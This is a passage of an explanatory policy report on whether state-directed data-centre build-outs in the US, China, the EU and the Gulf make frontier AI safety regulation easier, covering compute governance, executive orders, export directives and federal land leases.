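# Does state-directed compute build-out make frontier AI safety regulation easier or harder?

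## What is a state-directed compute build-out, and how does it differ from a market-led one?

Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that companies and governments will together spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. Private companies decide on and pay for most of this construction. Governments plan, finance, house or part-own some of it, above all in China but also in the United States, Europe and the Gulf. These governments may find it easier to hold AI developers to safety rules because they can attach conditions to the land, power or money they supply, but they may also find it harder because they now want the industry to grow.

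The rules in question concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training one takes an enormous amount of compute. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, a cluster called Colossus that belonged to the company xAI, held 200,000 chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put its hardware cost at $7 billion and its power draw at 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. A large developer now spreads its work over many such sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks compute, has OpenAI using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and analysts convert other chips into H100s by speed so that they can add them up. Chinese agencies count in EFLOPS, or quintillions of operations per second.)

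Safety regulation requires the developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft, and report large training runs, test results and accidents to an authority. The strictest rules also let that authority delay a release or stop a training run. Lawmakers often apply these duties only above a training-compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train the model. Testing and reporting cost little compared with a $7 billion cluster, but stopping a run is expensive because the cluster keeps costing money, and it may let a rival get there first.

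### The ladder of state involvement

A build-out is state-directed when a government decides its scale, location, ownership or users through plans, money, land, state firms or equity. It is market-led when companies decide these things within general law. Few real projects sit at either extreme, so it helps to rank them from least to most state involvement.

1. General permits. The company finds its own site and money, and applies for the same planning, environmental and grid approvals as any other industrial builder. Colossus, a privately owned machine, belongs roughly here.
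2. Help with land and power. At Paducah in Kentucky, the federal government is opening part of a former uranium enrichment plant to a 1.8-gigawatt data centre campus. According to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate the campus and the energy company NextEra to build and own its power supply. Private investors are to put in more than $100 billion.
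3. Conditional leases or subsidies. The European Union (EU) is offering public money for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that companies will run. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform states that the operators may buy hardware from suppliers in Europe or like-minded countries. That condition concerns supply chains, but a condition about model safety could take the same legal form.
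4. Equity stakes. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, intends to deepen its strategic investment in AI and chip companies, as its general manager told a conference that China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) covered. The state's stake in those companies would be indirect, through a firm it controls.
5. A network run by state firms. China is also drafting a plan for a national network of data centres, most of which China Mobile and another state operator, China Telecom, would run.
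6. A state laboratory. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a US government machine built for research. It was the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2022 and 2023, in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, and it cost about $600 million.

A government can be involved in computing projects to different degrees at the same time. The US Department of Energy runs the Frontier supercomputer and also provides land to Brookfield, and these two roles give it very different powers over how the chips are used.

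### Data centres, companies and models

The ladder measures how deeply a state is involved in building facilities, not how much control it has over AI models. Owning a data centre, owning an AI company and controlling a model are separate things, as the private sector already shows. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes; they rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX runs its own frontier laboratory but rents some of its capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Google's own chips serve its laboratory DeepMind, other internal work and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip ownership. A company that rents out hardware has some power over its customers because it can cut off supply, but it does not write their test plans or choose their release dates.

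State ownership is distinct from state control over AI development. A government could own every server in a province and know little about the models its customers train there. It could hold a tenth of an AI company's shares and have no vote on a release. It could also stop a training run by law without owning any servers or shares.

Some AI governance researchers call this last route "soft nationalization", in which a government gradually gains control over frontier developers while private owners keep the companies. The government can do this through oversight of daily operations, security requirements, limits on customers or compute, a say in management, and sometimes a shareholding. These researchers expect the United States to go this way and regard an outright takeover as a last resort, because the parent companies are worth trillions of dollars, their laboratories are tightly integrated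 with the rest of the business, and a seizure would meet fierce legal resistance. One critic replies that these are obstacles for a normal technology, but that a government truly alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would find a way around them. The two sides disagree mostly about how worried governments will become, and both accept that control can grow a long way before ownership changes.

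State ownership of data centres makes safety regulation easier only if it gives the state some influence over models that it could not have gained by passing a law.

### Where the build-outs stand in late 2026

The American build-out is overwhelmingly private. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, and their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. Not all of that goes into AI, but AI drives the increase. The companies are straining to pay for it. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

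The federal government also helps, mostly by providing land. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that, besides Paducah, the Department of Energy has announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the department has picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a data centre with two gigawatts of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). It also asked for private proposals at Oak Ridge but did not take them up, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*. These sites are a small part of the whole build-out. The investment at Paducah, where construction should finish in 2031, is roughly a seventh of what four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

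Land and power may still be worth more to a developer than their price suggests. In Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is worse than a doubling of its electricity price. A state can therefore offer companies a lot if it can shorten their wait for power.

China's build-out is harder to measure because the published totals count different things. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (June 2026) described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected computing hubs. Sovereign debt and state investment funds would supply most of the money, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The article's unnamed sources stressed that discussions were at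 an early stage. The total excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

The official figure, announced on 31 July, is twice as large. A spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's chief economic planning agency, said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The spokesperson added that the sector relied mainly on investment by enterprises. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account if the official total includes investment by private firms. But "enterprises" in China also include state-owned ones such as China Mobile, so the split between public and private money remains unclear. In September the industry ministry published another total, 3.8 trillion yuan by the end of 2030 for all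 information infrastructure, China Daily reported. That category is broader but the sum is smaller, which suggests that the two agencies are using different definitions. In late August the planning commission was still devising a mechanism to finance the investment, according to Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026).

Even the larger figure, spread over five years, is less than the four American companies plan to spend in 2026, although Bloomberg notes that data centres cost less to build in China. But the capacity grew 177% in the year to June 2026, reaching 2,185 EFLOPS. The industry ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 and says it now monitors computing power nationwide.

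The Chinese state often directs where data centres are built without dictating who owns them. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) sets out a layout of eight national hubs and ten clusters, several of them in western regions with cheap wind and solar power. Private companies have followed this layout, and twenty of the country's thirty leading private computing companies have set up in Inner Mongolia, with combined investments of more than 200 billion yuan. Nearer to Beijing, Langfang has 36 data centres serving Huawei, the online retailer JD.com and others, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). The Chinese system is thus a planned network with many owners, in which state telecoms firms have the largest assigned role.

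The EU's build-out is still mostly a plan. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, offering €10 billion of public money in the hope of drawing €20 billion more from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, half the number in Colossus in early 2025, although newer chips are more powerful. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion had been committed at that point. Under the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), private consortia will establish and operate the sites, and public bodies will buy computing time from them. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing agency, extended the bidding deadline in November. EuroHPC JU (2026)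 calls the public side an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders make the investment less risky. Public bodies can therefore set terms in their contracts, but they will not own the sites.

In the Gulf, governments offer energy and capital to attract developers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy rank the United Arab Emirates beside the United States as the most competitive place to build, because large projects move fastest in those two countries. They calculate that a war-related delay of a year and a half would push the Emirates down to fourth. Pilz and colleagues judged in 2025 that most government-backed projects in the Gulf and Europe were small compared with the leading American systems. They added that the United States controls chip production and could cut off the supply to these projects. US decisions on chip exports therefore limit how far a Gulf government can direct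 its own build-out.

The private share of AI compute has risen steeply worldwide. Companies held about 40% of the AI supercomputing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the total computing power of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private machines grew 2.7-fold. The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so the percentages are rough, but a separate Epoch AI count based on chip purchases shows a similar trend. In that count, the hyperscalers (operators of very large cloud data centres) Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

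Both counts classify machines by owner, so they don't distinguish projects that mix state and private involvement. Brookfield's campus on federal land at Paducah would count as private. A data centre owned by China Mobile, a commercial company under state control, could count as either. The figures do show that a government that wants to influence frontier AI by owning the hardware starts from a small base, and that governments outside China are mostly supporting a build-out that companies lead.

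### Leverage, visibility and racing

Whether state direction makes safety regulation easier depends on which of three things a regulator finds difficult. One is leverage, the ability to make a developer do something costly for safety, including stopping. State direction increases leverage if it lets a regulator get a test, a security upgrade or a halt that a private builder under general law would have refused or fought at length in court. But the power has to be usable, so a safety clause in a lease adds no leverage if the agency that signed the lease would never risk the project by enforcing it.

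Visibility is knowledge of where compute is, what runs on it and what risks the resulting models carry, and some groups may have more of it than others. A planning ministry may know how busy each data centre is, while the officials concerned about dangerous models know nothing about what the chips are training. Regulation becomes easier when those officials learn more. Visibility to the public and rival states also matters, because citizens need to hear of a risk before they can object to it, and no foreign government will trust a promise that it cannot check.

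Racing means cutting safety effort to reach a capability before a rival does. Private developers race for customers and investors. Governments race too, and some say so. When the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced the Paducah project, he said that federal land would help to ensure "the United States wins the AI race". Judged by its effect on racing, state direction makes regulation easier if it takes pressure off developers, for instance by guaranteeing them compute whether or not they release first, and harder if the government becomes another competitor unwilling to come second.

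## How much leverage do regulators have when private companies own the compute?

Regulators could have considerable leverage over privately owned compute, because AI chips are physical objects that are scarce and hard to hide in large numbers. How much of that leverage they can use depends on the law. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, yet the United States has no statute written to let an agency block a dangerous model. The Biden and Trump administrations have relied instead on the Defense Production Act of 1950, export controls and voluntary agreements. The EU has far less compute but has given its regulator stronger powers.

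### Why regulators start with compute

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Anyone can copy published data or a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip can only be in one place, and nobody else can use it while one customer is using its full capacity.

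Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable because an AI supercomputer in 2024 had tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts, and needed permits, a large power connection and a building that could cover several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government with authority over either firm can therefore influence who gets chips anywhere.

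Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties give a government three options. It could monitor AI development by requiring companies to report large clusters and training runs. It could change how compute is allocated, for instance to give safety researchers more of it or to slow the overall pace of AI development. It could also enforce rules by denying chips to developers who break them. More ambitious enforcement ideas include chips that cannot be linked into large clusters, chips that an authority can switch off remotely, and training runs that need the consent of several parties. Sastry and colleagues warn that some such ideas still need fundamental research, and they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

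The hardware has all four properties, whoever owns it. A private data centre is as visible from a satellite as a public one. Private ownership matters because the company holding the chips can exclude users, so a regulator has to act through that company and needs a law or an agreement to do so.

### How many chips a large training run needs

The US government's 2023 reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of that size in 100 days, using chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed in a number format that developers commonly use for training.

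- 100 days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds.
- In that time one chip performs 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.
- The run therefore needs 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21), or about 29,000 chips.

An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so 29,000 chips draw about 37 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Few buildings can supply that much power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A regulator could keep a list of that many sites and visit them.

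The list has grown since then, and a run of this size is now ordinary for the largest developers. Colossus, with its 200,000 chips, could finish one in about two weeks. OpenAI, with 1.7 million H100 equivalents, could in principle handle nearly sixty at once. But few companies have this much compute even now, and that matters more to a regulator than the number of runs.

A developer could try to stay off the list by using a tenth of the chips for 1,000 days, though rivals would have overtaken its model by then. It could also split the run across many smaller sites, and Sastry and colleagues concede that compute would become harder to detect if such training became practical. More fundamentally, regulators who find a data centre still can't tell which models run in it. Most data centres also do other computing, and only the operator can tell the jobs apart.

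### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Many developers rent their compute, so the operator is often a cloud company. It knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. With the arithmetic above, it can use this information to calculate the largest model the customer could have trained. A law could require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone renting thousands of chips, report training runs above a threshold and cut off customers that a regulator has barred. Cutting off a customer is technically trivial. The bluntest method, as Sastry and colleagues point out, is to disconnect the chips from the network or the power supply.

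A rule that bound only the five largest hyperscalers would cover most of the world's AI compute. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

Cloud companies are imperfect gatekeepers. They do not normally inspect what their customers compute, and Sastry and colleagues note that making them do so would raise privacy concerns. Regulators cannot tell from a record that 29,000 chips ran for 100 days whether the resulting model can help someone design a pathogen. Cloud companies also have a commercial reason not to scrutinize a frontier developer, which may be one of their largest customers. Where one company owns both the chips and the laboratory, as Google and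 SpaceX do, there is no intermediary.

### Statutory powers in Washington and Brussels

The United States first tried to use compute in this way in 2023, when Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

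The authority was statutory, but one president had chosen to use it and the next could stop. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. It gave officials some visibility but no power to delay a release. By most outside estimates, developers released no model trained with more than 10^26 operations in that time, although the duty also covered runs still in progress.

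The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is harder to undo because repealing it would take new legislation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which would take about 2,900 chips in the example above. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The delays that governments have debated since late 2025 mainly concern other parts of the Act.

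The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, about a fifth of what the hardware in Colossus cost. Losing the European market would probably hurt more than the fine. The Act applies to any developer who sells there, wherever the chips are, so the EU's leverage comes from its customers rather than its few data centres. That leverage is also limited to those customers, since a developer could keep a model out of Europe and go on training it in Texas.

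Four months is too short to judge these powers, but one earlier episode suggests that developers may cooperate before anyone compels them. On 1 June, two months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The model's abilities had alarmed officials since April. Anthropic may have agreed because the powers were coming, or it might have agreed without them.

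### A voluntary framework and an abrupt order

The Trump administration's first plan for frontier models was voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, with no compute threshold. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that the administration was overseeing AI models, since that would be "government overreach".

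Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had read it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA may have learned a great deal from early access, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did, or whether 30 days was enough to find anything.

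By then the government had already shown that it could order a company to restrict access to its models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for every customer. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, says the directive came three days after the models launched. It identifies the directive as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, and says this was the first use of that power against a commercially available AI model.

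The warning had come from Amazon, a cloud company that rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that rival models could do the same without any trick. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the letter gave no specifics, and two weeks later Axios found it unclear how the company had resolved the concerns.

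On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

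This is the strongest use of leverage over a private frontier developer so far. Within hours, Anthropic shut down models that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Within three weeks, it had made promises about models it had not yet released. The government owned none of the chips, but it improvised its action from an export law that fits the purpose badly. The law restricts who may use a model, but not how a developer trains it or uses it internally. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users in time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the next directive and keep serving Americans.

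The threat made participation in the system less voluntary. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sobhan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Before the administration finished its framework, Hess (2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

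The directive also cut allies off from tools they had been using for cyber defence, according to Axios. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. Sastry and colleagues had listed this kind of decoupling among the ways compute controls can backfire. A government that abruptly uses its leverage over private companies gives other governments a reason to build compute beyond its reach.

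### The September accord and the bills before Congress

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A White House task force adopted its charter in October and met the six companies on 3 December.

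That meeting set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, which remain nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Auditors with real access could find problems that no official would have known to look for. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and the accord gives nobody the power to stop a release over an auditor's findings.

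Congress could give regulators the power to block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would grant that power, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up a system of evaluations. None would override stronger state laws, which leaves room for measures like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

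| Bill | Who tests the models | Control over releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before each release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |

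Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This fairly describes June, when two companies found they needed official approval to serve the public. A statute would add published criteria and a procedure developers could plan around. Anthropic asked for much the same on the day of the directive, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

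The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which no American measure has yet done. The government could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the inputs that go into frontier models. Compute is one such input, so this is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as covering the training run. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The commerce secretary could begin issuing emergency halt orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

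None of this is law yet. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill under Republican Jay Obernolte (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*), but he has not formally joined the revised version.

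### The limits, and which of them ownership would remove

Since January 2025, the US government has not used compute to get safety measures from American frontier developers. The June order depends on tests of cyber ability, the Fable 5 directive restricted access to finished models, and the accord concerns how companies manage themselves. The government does restrict exports of AI chips, and Sastry and colleagues count such controls among the early steps in compute governance. But those controls put no safety duties on developers at home, so compute governance is largely untested on the companies with the most compute. Owning the chips would have added little to the government's power on 12 June. It could add more at the training stage, where American officials currently have the least say, but several of the obstacles they face have little to do with who owns the data centre.

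Companies can weaken regulators' leverage by lobbying. The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May gave the government up to 90 days of early access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed in June allowed 30 days. State ownership would remove the shareholders behind some of this pressure, but the managers of a state firm would still have targets to meet and might find it easier to reach a minister. Competition with China also created pressure. Trump's own explanation, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that the United States was leading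 China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. A president whose government owned the data centres would have at least as much reason to think so.

Companies also know far more than regulators about their own models. In June the government acted on a tip from one company about another and then could not, or would not, show its evidence. A state that owned the data center would know roughly what a cloud company knows now, but it would still need skilled evaluators with access to the model to learn what the model can do. The SAFE AI Act would put such evaluators inside private companies without the government having to own the compute. Ownership alone would give the government that knowledge only in a state laboratory, where the people who train the model work for the government, and even there they may not work for the safety regulator.

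Better algorithms weaken any rule based on compute, whoever owns the hardware. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, the model that took 29,000 chips for 100 days would take about 3,600 chips three years later, and many more sites could train it. A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but must then watch more developers, including some that pose little risk. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models may be dangerous even though they never needed much compute. A government that owned every large data centre in the country would still miss those models.

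A training threshold also leaves out computation used after training. A model can often do better if it runs many copies of itself on a problem and picks the best answer, so its abilities depend partly on how much compute its user can afford. Most computing already goes to running finished models. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that this made up 90% of its machine-learning work. State ownership might help somewhat, because an owner can meter everything that runs on its chips and could limit how much compute a risky model gets. That would work only while the model stayed on those chips. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model elsewhere.

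## Does providing land, power, money or chips let a state demand more safety?

A government that supplies something a developer badly needs can ask for safety measures in return, usually without a new law. It can write the measures into a lease, a grant or a chip licence, and a developer that dislikes them can go elsewhere. This practice, known as conditionality, is the strongest argument that a state-directed build-out makes safety regulation easier. In January 2025 the US government planned such conditions for AI data centres on federal land, but it dropped them six months later, before anyone had signed a lease. Most governments that supply land, money or chips have used their bargaining power for other purposes.

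### What a fast site is worth

The more a developer values what a government supplies, the more safety the government can get in return. In Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre at least $500 million, which is over 5% of its total value. Losing the usual state tax incentives would cost about 60% as much, and moderate tariffs on AI servers about a third as much. Computing equipment makes up most of the capital cost and sells for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land makes little difference and a subsidy has to be very large to matter.

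By these figures, the most valuable thing most governments can offer is a site where power and permits come quickly. The Department of Energy's *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information* advertised federal land as having existing energy infrastructure and fast-tracked permits. Local opposition makes such sites more valuable, and officials are using federal land partly to overcome it, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Pounds reports that both counties around Oak Ridge are introducing two-year moratoriums on data centres, although these do not bind the city.

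But federal land does not always save time. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, warns that winning bidders must still negotiate complex leases, pass federal environmental reviews and secure a grid connection. At the Paducah site, Kentucky's utility regulator has to approve the power agreement, and construction will take until 2031. A developer would make few safety commitments in return for a site that opens no sooner than a private one.

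### The lease terms in Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He directed the defence and energy departments each to find at least three federal sites, if possible, for data centres able to train a model at or near the state of the art. Companies would own the buildings and pay all the costs, including a market rent. In return for the land and quick permits, they would take on several duties related to safety, which the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) sets out:

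- **Training plans.** Applicants had to describe the frontier training they intended to do at the site and propose security measures, including rules on access for staff and materials.
- **Security standards.** Tenants would follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and these standards explicitly covered model weights.
- **Evaluations.** Owners or operators would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, to assess models for national-security "or other significant risks".
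- **Recurring assessments.** Tenants would work with the government at regular intervals on what the models developed at the site meant for national security.

The order also called for regulations on protecting the computing hardware, with penalties for breaking them.

The evaluation duty applied to any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site, so a developer that served customers from federal land would have had to open its best model to evaluation even if it had trained that model elsewhere. Biden's earlier reporting rule only required companies to tell the government what their own tests had found, whereas this agreement would have involved government scientists in the testing.

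The order gave the government much less power to stop anything. No clause made a lease depend on the result of an evaluation or allowed an official to pause a training run. The departments had to include the terms only where they judged them consistent with their legal authority and with national security or the public interest. The duty to sign the agreement also fell on whoever owned or operated the data centre, which might not be the company training the model. An operator such as Brookfield would have had to pass the duty on to its customers.

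The government also made other demands in the same leases, which left it less room to ask for safety. Tenants had to bring new clean power that matched their consumption hour by hour, buy or plan to buy American-made chips, and offer some of their spare capacity to start-ups. Each demand made a fast site less valuable to them. The leases were also to set a target of full operation by the end of 2027, which would have made officials reluctant to delay a tenant over a missed safety test.

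Nobody signed a lease on these terms. Biden's order set a deadline of 31 March 2025 for inviting bids, but by then Trump was in office. In April the Energy Department named 16 possible sites, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 23 July Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked Biden's order and sped up federal permits for data centres. The new order kept the policy of opening federal land and offered large projects financial support such as loans, grants and tax incentives, but it dropped the safety duties. ANS's *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025) reports that the order, an AI action plan and the department's choice of four sites came out in quick succession.

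### What the Energy Department asks for instead

The Department of Energy invited bids for land at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah between September and November 2025. According to Perkins Coie, it would judge them on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that tenants at Idaho receive no federal funding and pay mainly in cash. An online procurement tracker's summary of the department's *Request for Proposals* for Oak Ridge puts "Return to the Government" and financial capability at the top of the criteria. For Paducah, the same tracker lists a separate national-security check for foreign influence.

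| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Solicitations of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned use | A description of the frontier training planned for the site | Plans for construction, finance and permits |
| Security | Standards that cover model weights | Site security and checks on foreign ownership |
| Model testing | An agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None listed |
| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | New generation, with a preference for nuclear and geothermal |
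| Timetable | Full operation by the end of 2027 | Up to 18 months to develop and one to two years to build |

Neither law firm mentions model weights or evaluations among the terms. The draft lease for Oak Ridge lets the department end the tenancy in a national emergency, according to the tracker's summary. A president alarmed by a model might be able to use that clause, but it would give officials no right to examine the model beforehand.

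The change had nothing to do with legal authority. Perkins Coie traces the department's power to lease this land mainly to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which both Biden and Trump could use. The department could still ask tenants for more. Its Idaho terms allow them to pay partly in kind and to discuss providing computing resources, so a tenant could in principle pay some of its rent by giving government evaluators access to models or chips.

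The Department of Energy has so far chosen winners only for Paducah and Savannah River. Its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, stressed that the selection of Amentum for Savannah River was not a final award (NNSA, 2026). The department had expected to announce a choice for Idaho in December 2025 but does not appear to have done so.

None of the winners trains frontier models, so any safety duty would have to apply to the developers that rent space from them. Pounds reports that in late August the department was still working to complete and sign the leases for Paducah and for Portsmouth in Ohio, so it still had time to add such a duty. New terms will be much harder to obtain once it signs.

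### Public computing time in Europe and Britain

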